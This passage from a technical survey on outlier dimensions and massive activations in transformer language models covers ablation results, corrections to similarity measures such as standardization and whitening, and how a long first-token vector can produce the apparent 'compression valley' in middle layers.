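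Removing a dominant direction early in the network can cause damage that restoring it later does not repair. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the direction of greatest variance in the residual stream, which massive activations largely determine. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing this direction from the output of one early feed-forward block raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91. Restoring its original value in the middle of the network left the loss at 10.82, evidently because the layers in between depended on it.

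The effect of disabling outlier dimensions also depends on how many are disabled. In a GPT-2 with 770 million parameters, Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling one dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied perplexity by more than 300. Timkey and van Schijndel removed dimensions one at a time, so their test would miss a function that several dimensions share.

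### What normalization does to the remaining values

Zeroing a large value can also change all the other values, because the next normalization rescales the whole vector. Suppose that a token has the value $m$ in one dimension and that the rest of its vector has length $r$. Since RMSNorm brings every vector to the same length, zeroing the large value makes every other entry grow by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{m^2}{r^2}}.$$

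LLaMA2-7B's largest massive activation is about 2,600. If the other 4,095 entries all had the median magnitude of 0.2, their norm $r$ would be about 12.8, and zeroing the massive activation would make them roughly 200 times larger in the next block's normalized input. The damage could then come as much from distorting the ordinary dimensions as from losing the outlier.

This is another reason ablation in the last layer looks harmless. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a dimension by setting its LayerNorm scale and bias to zero. These act after the rescaling, and no further normalization follows in the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet. But when all layers of BERT are changed, every later normalization acts on a vector without its outliers.

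### Zero or the usual value

Replacing a dimension's value with zero is also arbitrary, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, because nothing makes zero a neutral value for the model. A common alternative is to use the dimension's mean, which gives very similar results when the mean is near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on sets of grammar-related units. The resulting drops in performance had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five models with near-zero means, but 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero.

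For an outlier dimension, the choice can decide the result. Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters. The one with standard attention developed a dominant dimension whose value was nearly the same for every token. They changed that dimension in the input to attention, sometimes only for the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, and sometimes only for the values, which are the content it passes on:

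| Change to the dominant dimension | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Zero, for queries and keys only | 1,691% |
| Zero, for values only | 7.6% |
| Zero, for all three | 2,765% |
| Mean over tokens, for all three | 7.9% |

The arithmetic explains the contrast. A query is a weighted sum of the input's dimensions. If dimension $j$ has the value $c$ for every token, then

$$q = \sum_{i\neq j} w_i h_i + c\,w_j,$$

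where $w_i$ is the column of the query matrix that multiplies dimension $i$. The last term is the same for every token, so it acts as a bias. Zeroing the dimension deletes the bias, while the mean preserves it and removes only the variation between tokens. The model therefore depends heavily on the dimension's level and very little on its variation.

Rescaling can't easily explain this result, since the damage occurs when only the queries and keys lose the dimension and the values keep it. The effect depends on the architecture. In a model that replaces attention with a recurrence in which the influence of old tokens gradually decays, zeroing the dominant dimension raised perplexity by only 9.9%.

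The mean works much less well for massive activations. In the invented table at the start of this report, dimension 4 is 1,900 at the first token and close to 0 elsewhere, so its mean is about 475. Replacing the whole column with 475 gives every token a value that none of them had. A better replacement is the average value at the same position in other texts. Delisle and Tan tried both on the direction of greatest variance, in the middle of each network:

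| Model | Loss, unchanged | Overall mean | Mean at same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing the direction's value with its mean at each position restores the loss completely. Nearly all the extreme values in these models are at the first token, and leaving that token out reduces the direction's share of the variance from about 97% to 4% or less. In Qwen, the share stays above 99% without the first token, so extreme values must also occur at later tokens. Their positions probably differ between texts, which would explain why the position mean only partly restores the loss.

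Raman and colleagues replaced massive activations right after the last matrix of the feed-forward block. Replacing them with zeros raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity from 6.9 to about 21,600. Replacing them with the mean did as much damage, but this was the mean of the whole table, which is presumably close to zero. GPT-2's perplexity rose only from 14.8 to 14.9. Delisle and Tan also found that GPT-2 tolerated the removal of its dominant direction from an early feed-forward block. The higher loss in their table may therefore come from giving ordinary tokens an unusual value, not from what was removed from the first token.

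Raman and colleagues also found that removing the large values one step earlier, before the last matrix, was nearly harmless even in Llama-3.1-8B, where perplexity rose only to 7.1. They conclude that most massive activations can be eliminated safely. This is hard to reconcile with the collapse caused by removing them one step later. Their threshold may explain the discrepancy, because it counts only magnitudes above 100. A value of 90 would count as eliminated, yet it could still be far larger than everything else in the token's vector and have the same effect after normalization.

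### What the dimensions do

The evidence suggests that layers before the last use outlier dimensions mainly for attention. Dettmers and colleagues zeroed the outlier features in one layer at a time, so that errors couldn't build up, and measured the largest share of attention each token gives to any other. The average fell from about 40% to about 20%. Zeroing random dimensions instead lowered it by at most 0.3 percentage points.

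Puccetti and colleagues saw a similar effect in BERT. In many heads of the tenth layer, most tokens attend to the same few tokens, often special markers and punctuation. This pattern vanished in an example sentence when they removed the two outlier dimensions. Across 1,500 texts, tokens with larger values in these dimensions tended to receive more attention, although the correlation was negative in some early and final layers. Together with the large effect on queries and keys in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, these results suggest that outlier dimensions help attention concentrate on particular tokens.

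No attention follows the last layer, so outlier dimensions must do something else there. A token's score is the sum $\sum_j u_{wj}h_j$, where $h_j$ is the final hidden state's value in dimension $j$ and $u_{wj}$ is token $w$'s entry for that dimension in the unembedding matrix. If $u_{wj}$ is the same for all tokens, dimension $j$ adds the same amount to every score and leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if $h_j$ is very large. Dimension $j$ affects the prediction only to the extent that $u_{wj}$ differs between tokens.

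Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied this layer in eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for dimensions whose values were among the most extreme 1% for at least half of 50,000 texts, and found between 4 and 38 per model. They then zeroed all of them at once and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly:

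| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. So the last layer's outliers can matter a great deal, at least when they are all zeroed together.

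In five of the eight models, the outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia 12B and zeroed the other 5,084, the model mostly predicted a few tokens such as "the" and "a". The outlier dimensions raise the scores of these tokens by a nearly constant amount. Even where the full model predicts "States", they raise the score of "the" by about 5, which increases its odds about 150-fold against a token whose score they don't change. The remaining dimensions have to outweigh this increase whenever a rarer word fits better.

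The exceptions are Stable LM, Gemma and OPT. In OPT and Gemma, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the score sum to almost zero, which fits the tiny loss of accuracy from removing them. Pythia's training also shows that a model can have outliers before it depends on them. At step 4,000 it had 38 outlier dimensions, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 8.7 at the end of training.

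Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite in BERT, which predicted frequent tokens more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier could explain the difference. It may also matter where the outliers are ablated. Zeroing them in the last layer of a decoder removes their direct contribution to predicting common words, whereas disabling them in every layer of BERT disrupts how the model processes context. Predictions made with much less information about the context would be most accurate if they favored common words.

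### Solving a task with one dimension

Rudman and colleagues argued that outlier dimensions can also hold knowledge about a task. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. In each fine-tuned model, they took the dimension of highest variance and classified every sentence by whether its value there was above or below a threshold. They chose the threshold and its direction on training data. These are the average accuracies over the five tasks and four runs:

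| Model | Full model | Threshold on one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% |

GPT-2 loses very little. Pythia-410M's results vary widely around their average. The threshold matched the full model's 91.4% on one task but reached only 47.7% on another, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

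These results show that an outlier dimension can contain the answer after fine-tuning, but it may not have contained the answer before. Fine-tuning trains the model to separate the two classes, and the separation could appear in many dimensions at once. In BERT, for example, the highest-variance dimension did poorly on a question-answering task, but the fifth-largest outlier came within 0.6% of the full model's performance. Even when the answer can be read from a dimension, the model may not use that dimension to produce it.

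Delisle and Tan got quite different results from models without fine-tuning. They trained simple classifiers for sentiment, topic and emotion on activations from the middle of eight networks. Removing the direction of greatest variance never lowered average accuracy by more than 0.02 points. In GPT-2, classifiers reached 80.02% on the full activations, 80.04% with that direction removed and 38.19% using only that direction.

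### Importance to the model and weight in a measure

Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest example that a dimension's importance to the model's computation doesn't determine how much weight it should have in a measure. Replacing the values along the model's dominant direction with their overall mean raises the loss from 2.58 to 8.44, so the model can hardly predict text without the right values there. But removing the same direction only changes the classifiers' accuracy from 86.20% to 86.27%, so almost everything they can learn about a text's content lies in other directions.

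Any variance-based measure still gives that direction 99.9% of the weight. Delisle and Tan trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs activations from a small number of learned directions, on this model. It explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The size of a dimension is also partly arbitrary, because rescaling methods like SmoothQuant can change it without changing what the model computes. If such a method shrinks a dimension tenfold and enlarges the matching weights to compensate, ablating the dimension does the same damage as before, but its contribution to squared Euclidean distance falls to a hundredth. Distance and cosine are computed from the dimension values alone, so they don't reflect the weights that help determine each dimension's effect on the output.

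If a similarity measure gave more weight to the dimensions the model depends on most, the weights would vary with the ablation method. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the dominant dimension's importance is 2,765% when its value is replaced with zero and 7.9% when it is replaced with the mean. The second figure is more relevant to a similarity measure, which compares tokens with one another, because it reflects how much the differences between tokens matter. The dimension's constant level is essential to attention, but it can't show which tokens the model represents alike.

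The same reasoning doesn't justify ignoring outlier dimensions altogether. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the dimension with the highest variance separates positive from negative reviews almost as well as the whole model does, so a measure that left it out would discard real information. That is a reason to include it, but scaled so that it counts no more than any of the other 767 dimensions.

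## How can a measure be corrected for outlier dimensions?

Researchers usually correct the hidden states before computing angles or distances from them. Each common correction removes something different. In these formulas, $x$ is one token's vector. The mean vector $\mu$, the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of dimension $j$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ come from a reference sample of tokens.

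| Correction | Formula | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | $x-\mu$ | The shared offset | Unequal variances |
| Standardization | $(x_j-\mu_j)/\sigma_j$ for each $j$ | The offset and the unequal variances of single dimensions | Correlations between dimensions |
| All-but-the-top | $(x-\mu)-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(u_i\cdot(x-\mu)\big)u_i$ | The offset and the $D$ directions of highest variance, $u_1$ to $u_D$ | Everything in the other directions |
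| Ranks | Replace $x_j$ with its rank among the entries of $x$ | The size of extreme values | Their place at the top or bottom |
| Deletion | $x_j = 0$ for the chosen dimensions | Everything in those dimensions | All other dimensions, unchanged |
| First-token exclusion | Drop the first row of the table | Massive activations at that token | Large columns, and extreme values at other tokens |
| Whitening | $\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$ | The offset, unequal variances and correlations | Equal variance in every direction |

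Mu and Viswanath developed the third method in *All-but-the-Top* (2017) for older word vectors that ignore context. They suggest removing about one direction for every 100 dimensions, which is 7 or 8 in a model with 768 dimensions. In their word-similarity tests, the correction improved the match with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, and the average gain across all 14 was 1.7 points. The directions it removed largely reflected how common a word is.

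The published formula projects $x$ instead of $x-\mu$, which leaves the constant $-u_i\cdot\mu$ along each removed direction. In the last layer of XLNet, where dimension 667 has a mean of 180, this would leave about −180 in that dimension of every vector and push all cosines back toward 1. The version in the table avoids this by projecting $x-\mu$.

Comparing two vectors by ranks means computing Spearman's correlation. If $r_j$ and $s_j$ are the ranks of dimension $j$ in the two vectors and there are no ties, it is

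$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)(s_j-\bar r)}{\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{d+1}{2}.$$

A dimension that is the largest in both vectors contributes $3(d-1)/(d(d+1))$, or about $3/d$, to their Spearman rank correlation. With 768 dimensions that is about 0.004, whether the value is 18 or 18,000. Computing ranks also requires no reference sample. But if the ordinary dimensions have different averages, their ranks will still be similar across unrelated tokens, so this method doesn't remove every shared offset.

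*Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues, 2019) proposed replacing values with their ranks when comparing vectors that have a few extreme entries. For GloVe vectors, which have such entries, using ranks raised the correlation between similarity scores and human ratings from 0.408 to 0.460 on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs rated for similarity. Word2Vec vectors have far fewer extreme entries, and ranks made no difference or did slightly worse. Ranks discard the distances between values, which can make the measure worse when there are no outliers to correct.

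### The same words under different corrections

The choice of correction can change which words look alike. In the earlier example, the vectors were (1, 0, 10) for "cat", (0.8, 0.6, 2) for "dog" and (−0.6, 0.8, 10) for "tax", with two ordinary dimensions followed by a large one. Suppose the ordinary dimensions each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5 in the reference sample. The large dimension is 10 for three quarters of the words and 2 for the rest, so its mean is 8 and its variance is 12.

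| Pair | No correction | Mean subtraction | Standardization | Deletion of the large dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.93 | −0.82 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| dog, tax | 0.89 | −0.88 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| cat, tax | 0.98 | 0.68 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

After mean subtraction, "cat" and "tax" are still the most similar pair. The large dimension is now 2 for both and −6 for "dog", so it still outweighs the ordinary dimensions. Standardization divides it by 3.46 and makes "cat" and "dog" the most similar pair. Deleting the dimension instead gives the same similarity ranking with larger gaps, because a standardized dimension still counts as one of three. In a real model it would be one of hundreds or thousands, so the two methods would usually give closer results.

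In this example, removing the top principal component has the same effect as deleting the third dimension, because the direction of highest variance is exactly the third axis.

### The test against human ratings

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four of these corrections in every layer of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They used four datasets in which people had rated how similar or related two words are: RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500.

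The ratings apply to words without context, so the researchers needed a single vector for each word. They ran 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences containing the word through the model and averaged the word's vectors. For words made of several tokens, they averaged the token vectors too. This gave them 1,894 words and 4,577 pairs.

For each layer, they computed the similarity of every pair, correlated the results with the human ratings, and averaged the correlations over the four datasets. They did this for uncorrected cosine, mean subtraction, standardization, all-but-the-top with seven directions removed, and ranks.

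Standardization worked best overall. It improved on uncorrected cosine in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Using ranks helped in every layer of all four models, though often less than standardization did.

All-but-the-top generally helped but was sensitive to the number of directions removed. With seven removed, the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched human ratings poorly. Removing only one direction worked better in RoBERTa, but in GPT-2's last layer, removing directions did not help significantly, however many were removed.

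Mean subtraction helped in most cases but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The rogue dimensions there have exceptionally high variance, which subtracting a constant doesn't change. The space then looked more isotropic by average cosine, but one to three dimensions still determined which pairs scored as similar, as happens with "cat" and "tax" in the example.

Earlier work had found that the final layers of these models hardly matched human ratings, which suggested that they give up general word meaning to specialize in prediction. After correction, the late layers matched the ratings as well as the middle layers did, or better. The late layers do contain information about word meaning, but a few dimensions had kept cosine similarity from reflecting it.

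This is strong evidence that uncorrected cosine can create an apparent loss of quality, since the corrections use no human ratings and add no information about the words. However, the result applies only to word meaning, not to how late layers represent a particular passage, because averaging hundreds of contexts cancels much of what a vector contains about any one sentence. The average over datasets also gives the 65 pairs in RG65 as much weight as the 3,500 in SimVerb.

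### Matching the correction to the outlier

Excluding the first token can correct for extreme cells. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, had to do this when averaging the token vectors of short texts, because including the first token gave any two words a cosine similarity of about 1.000 in models such as Qwen2-0.5B and Phi-3-mini.

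The invented table of four tokens shows why. The average of its rows is 475 in dimension 4, where only the first token has a large value, and 30.5 in dimension 2, where all four do. Dimension 4 then holds 99.6% of the average vector's squared size. Leaving out the first token removes this massive activation, and the average in dimension 4 drops to 0.2. The average in dimension 2, the rogue dimension, is still 30.3, which is now more than 99.9% of the squared size.

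Something similar may have happened in Phi-3-mini. Even with the first token excluded, the baseline similarity in layer 8 was 0.805, while synonyms averaged only 0.689, so something other than meaning was probably still dominating the measure. GPT-2 is a clearer case, because its mean cosine stays high outside the first position.

The exclusion also misses massive activations at other tokens, such as the periods and line breaks in LLaMA2-7B. A rule based on vector length, such as dropping every token whose vector is many times longer than the median, would catch these too. It is best to drop the tokens before computing the mean and standard deviation, which they would otherwise distort.

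Standardizing a dimension without excluding outliers can let a single extreme value nearly erase that dimension for every other token. Suppose that one of 2,048 tokens has the value 1,900 in some dimension and that the others are near 0. The dimension's standard deviation is then about 42, so standardization shrinks the extreme value to about 45, but it also shrinks a difference of 0.2 between two ordinary values to about 0.005. The measure then loses any information that those small differences carry.

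Clipping replaces values beyond a limit with the limit itself. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) used it to check whether outlier dimensions affected a comparison of eight models by effective rank and participation ratio. The paper clipped the five dimensions of highest variance at three standard deviations, and the order of the models didn't change on either measure.

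This is weaker evidence than it looks, because clipping leaves a broad rogue dimension almost intact if its values follow a bell curve. Only about 0.3% of them would lie beyond three standard deviations. For the cell of 1,900, the limit would be about 126, still hundreds of times the size of an ordinary value. Standardizing the dimensions would have been a stricter check. In the same study, the largest dimension held only 9% of the variance on average, which is better evidence that no single dimension determined the results.

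Standardization rescales each coordinate separately, so it can fail to correct an outlier direction that is spread over many coordinates. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions, and one direction has a variance of 4,096 while all others have a variance of 1. That direction holds about half the total variance. If it lies along one coordinate, standardization cuts its share to 1 in 4,096. If a rotation has spread it evenly over all the coordinates, each coordinate has a variance of about 2, so standardization divides them all by the same number and the direction still holds about half the variance.

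Models trained with Adam usually fall between these extremes. Wang and colleagues found that the outlier direction in Llama 3-8B covers several coordinates. If ten coordinates rise and fall together, standardization leaves a direction with a variance of 10 out of a total of 4,096, which is seldom a problem. All-but-the-top removes a high-variance direction whether or not it aligns with the coordinates, but only if it ranks among the top $D$ in the reference sample. The direction Wang and colleagues were looking for did not stand out when they included ordinary tokens.

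### When does whitening help?

Whitening goes furthest, because it equalizes the variance of all directions and not only of the coordinates. To compute it, one splits the covariance matrix into directions $U$ and variances $\Lambda$, so that $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^\top$, and takes

$$\Sigma^{-1/2} = U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top.$$

This form, known as ZCA whitening, divides the data's component along each principal direction by its standard deviation and then rotates back to the original axes. After whitening, a direction that had almost no variance counts as much as the one that had the most.

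Correcting for outlier dimensions greatly improves results in some models. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* tested several corrections on XLM-R, using a task in which the model must find a sentence's translation among 1,000 candidates. Without correction, XLM-R found the right one 50.4% of the time. Deleting dimension 588, which contributed most of the mean cosine, raised this to only 53.0%, as expected if the dimension acts mainly as a constant offset. Deleting 18 large dimensions raised accuracy to 60.1%, and whitening raised it to 70.0%. Whitening may have helped partly by bringing the languages together, since sentences in some languages had been almost completely separate from the English ones.

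Whitening helped less with a relative of XLM-R fine-tuned to compare sentences. It raised the model's translation accuracy only from 85.2% to 87.4%, and it made the model slightly worse on all four sets of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings.

In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) found much the same in five models made for comparing texts. They estimated all the corrections from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and measured how many percentage points each correction changed the average score over several hundred tasks. The mean length is the length of the average vector, where each vector has length 1.

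| Model | Mean length | Mean subtracted | Mean direction removed | Top component removed | Top three removed | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | +0.58 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | +0.78 | −0.64 |
| bge-base | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.14 | −1.79 |
| nomic | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.04 | −0.70 |
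| MiniLM | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Whitening made all five models worse, while the milder corrections helped a little in the models with a long average vector. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Training for text comparison probably already weights the directions suitably, and whitening removes those weights.

The fourth column shows a variant of mean subtraction that removes each vector's whole component along the mean direction:

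$$x' = x - (x\cdot\hat\mu)\,\hat\mu, \qquad \hat\mu = \mu/\lVert\mu\rVert.$$

Ren and colleagues prefer this formula to plain subtraction because it is less sensitive to errors in the estimated mean. If the estimate has the right direction but the wrong length, subtraction leaves part of the offset, while the formula removes all of it. In a model with a single rogue dimension, the mean points almost entirely along that dimension, so the formula acts much like deleting it and removes its variance too. The formula might therefore succeed in the last layer of XLNet, where plain subtraction failed.

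### Noise and the reference sample

Whitening can amplify noise, because it enlarges the weakest directions most. A direction with a variance of one millionth grows by a factor of 1,000, even if its variation is only rounding error. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) therefore adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to every variance:

$$W = U(\Lambda+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}U^\top.$$

With $\epsilon$ = 0.01, the same direction grows by only a factor of 10, while a direction with variance 1 hardly changes. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same safeguard, after finding that plain whitening amplified weak directions too much.

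The constant doesn't make up for a small reference sample. For 768 dimensions, standardization requires estimating a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension, or 1,536 values in total. Whitening requires estimating the means and about 295,000 variances and covariances.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates the covariance in each layer from 600 hidden states and adds 0.001 to every variance. But 600 vectors can vary around their mean in at most 599 directions, so if the model has 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,497 directions have an estimated variance of 0 before the addition. In the whitened cosine, each of these directions counts 1,000 times as much as one with a variance of 1, so the result could depend mostly on directions the sample has no information about.

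The choice of texts matters as well as their number. Mu and Viswanath point out that a top direction computed from the dataset being tested will reflect what those texts have in common. For a set of headlines, that might be whatever marks a sentence as news. Removing this direction can help tell one headline from another, but it makes headlines harder to tell from other texts. They avoided this problem by computing the directions from the whole vocabulary.

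Any correction can remove the information being studied. The top directions of static word vectors reflect word frequency, so all-but-the-top, which removes them, is a poor choice for studying how a model represents frequency. In a fine-tuned model, the dimension with the highest variance may contain the answer to the task, which is a reason to standardize it instead of deleting it.

### What a paper should report

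A similarity score from hidden states is hard to interpret without four pieces of information.

A paper should name the texts it used, give the number of tokens and say whether they include the first token, punctuation and special markers. When Chakraborty and colleagues switched between three text collections, the participation ratio changed by up to a factor of three. The ranking of the eight models was more stable, but only with enough texts. The ranking from 10 texts had a correlation of 0.05 with the ranking from 1,000, while the ranking from 100 texts had a correlation of at least 0.98 with it.

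It matters where the vectors are measured, because vectors from the residual stream can differ greatly from their normalized copies. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares the geometry of small GPT-2 models with brain recordings, states that its vectors come from the output of each block and that those of the last block include the final normalization. This tells readers that a jump at the last layer may come from the normalization rather than the block.

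A paper that corrects a measure should report the formula, the reference sample, the number of directions removed and any constant such as $\epsilon$, because the result depends on all of them. It should also report whether the statistics were computed separately for each layer, since the rogue dimensions and their sizes differ between layers.

Some papers report results both with and without a correction. *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space* (2026) reports its measures for both original and whitened vectors, and the two sets of results were nearly identical in two of its datasets. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* repeats its comparison after removing the leading principal components, to test whether a few directions account for the result.

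Shravan calls mean subtraction essential for comparing the embedding tables of six recent models, but lists each word's nearest neighbours only after the correction. Most of those tables already had a low mean cosine before it, so the correction may have changed little. Listing the uncorrected neighbours too would have shown how much the correction changed them.

The mean cosine can be near 0 even when a correction has failed. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) cites mean cosines between 0.001 and 0.040, measured after whitening seven models, as confirmation that the correction worked. But whitening begins by subtracting the mean, and that step alone usually brings the average cosine close to 0. It did so in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where rogue dimensions still dominated the measure. A better check is to recompute the corrected similarities without the few dimensions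 that contribute most to their variation. If the ranking of pairs by similarity changes greatly, those dimensions still dominate the measure.

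## Do the middle layers compress, or does one token make it look so?

Including the first token in a measure can change what a paper reports about whole layers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) studied transformers and other language models. The hidden states of the middle layers appeared to occupy far fewer directions than those of the early and late layers, a dip that later papers call the compression valley.

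The dip is in the entropy of the table's spectrum, $H(X)$, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compute it for the tokens of one text, using the squared singular values of the uncentered table. When the entropy is near 0, a single direction holds almost all of the table's squared size, so the spectral anisotropy is close to 1.

Skean and colleagues also found that middle layers often give better vectors than the last layer for tasks such as classifying or retrieving texts. They explained the valley with the information bottleneck, the idea that a good representation discards whatever its task doesn't need. On this reading, entropy is low in the middle layers because the model has discarded detail and kept the essentials.

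But the entropy of a spectrum doesn't measure how much information a table contains. Multiplying the first row by 1,000 can bring the entropy close to 0, yet no information is lost, since dividing by 1,000 recovers the row. Massive activations at the first token have much the same effect.

### One long row is enough

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single row can produce the whole dip. Let $M = \lVert x_0\rVert^2$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the total squared length of all the other rows. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_0$ and row $x_i$, then

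$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

is the share of the other rows' squared length that lies along the first token's direction. The theorem is

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

The proof is short. The largest squared singular value is the greatest squared length that the table has along any one direction, $\sigma_1^2 = \max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\lVert Xv\rVert^2$. The first token's own direction is one candidate for $v$. Along it, the first row contributes $M$ and the others contribute $\alpha R$, so the maximum can't be smaller than their sum. Dividing by the table's total squared length gives a lower limit for the spectral anisotropy:

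$$A_{\mathrm{spec}} \ge p = \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

An upper limit for the entropy follows. For a given largest share, the entropy is highest when the remaining $r-1$ directions divide the rest equally, so

$$H(X) \le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1).$$

If the first token in a 1,024-token text has a squared length of 10,000, the others each have a squared length of 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.01, then $p$ is 10,010/11,023, or 0.908. The entropy is at most 0.94 and the effective rank at most about 2.6, however varied the other 1,023 tokens are. With $\alpha$ = 0, $p$ is 0.907 and the effective rank is at most 2.59, so the alignment hardly matters here.

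Two extreme cases with $\alpha$ = 0 show how little the measure then depends on the ordinary tokens:

| The 1,023 ordinary tokens | Effective rank without the first row | Effective rank of the whole table |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1.36 |
| All perpendicular to one another | 1,023 | 2.59 |

Centering the table doesn't help, since about 9,990 of the 10,000 units of squared length remain along the first token's direction. If the first token is 1,000 times as long as the others instead of 100 times, the effective rank of the whole table can't exceed 1.02. If a text contains several massive tokens, the effective rank can rise to about the number of those tokens, which is still tiny.

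### Does the first token set the curve in real models?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and two sizes of Pythia. In each layer they recorded the entropy, the length of the first token's vector and the share of attention heads in which that token receives at least 30% of the attention on average. The first token's length jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers, and the entropy fell at the same point. In Pythia 410M both changes always happened at layer 5, whatever the text. The same pattern appeared with code and prose, and in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

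Across the six models, the layer-to-layer changes in the first token's length and in the entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. The theorem makes such a strong correlation nearly inevitable, because the entropy is computed from a table that contains the first token's long row. The correlation also depends on the few layers where the length jumps. In Llama 3 8B, the first token is very long in almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate.

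The sizes of the theorem's two terms are more informative. In the middle layers, $\alpha R$ was small compared with $M$, which made up nearly all of the table's squared length. The bound computed without $\alpha$ was almost as tight as the full one. So in these layers the arrangement of the ordinary tokens had almost no influence on the entropy curve.

Gemma 7B shows the same valley for a different reason. Its first token's vector is long from the start, while the other tokens' vectors shrink and later grow again. This produces a valley because the measure depends only on the ratio of lengths.

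*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that spectral measures of a centered hidden state help predict whether an attention sink is about to form, beyond what current attention reveals, most clearly two to three layers ahead. This fits the account of Shi and colleagues, who find that the first token's vector grows before the token attracts attention. They also describe a collapse into few dimensions, but they mean that the first token's vector becomes nearly the same in every text. The other tokens within a text can still vary greatly.

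### Changing the model or changing the table

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause directly by preventing the massive activation from forming. In Llama 3 8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. The first token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others. The entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink at the first token dropped from 0.85–1 to zero. In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, massive activations develop in more than one step, and they had to block every step to remove the dip entirely.

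The text gives these entropies in bits, but the plots show normalized entropy, presumably the entropy divided by its maximum. An entropy of 0.45 bits corresponds to an effective rank of 1.4, so the table would still be close to a single direction after the intervention. If 0.45 is instead a normalized entropy, the effective rank for a text of 200 tokens is about 11.

The ablation shows that the massive activation causes the dip, but not what the ordinary tokens do in an undisturbed model, because the ablation changes the computation. Later tokens can no longer use the first one as a sink, so their vectors change too. Entropy could rise because the long row is gone, because the other rows vary more, or both.

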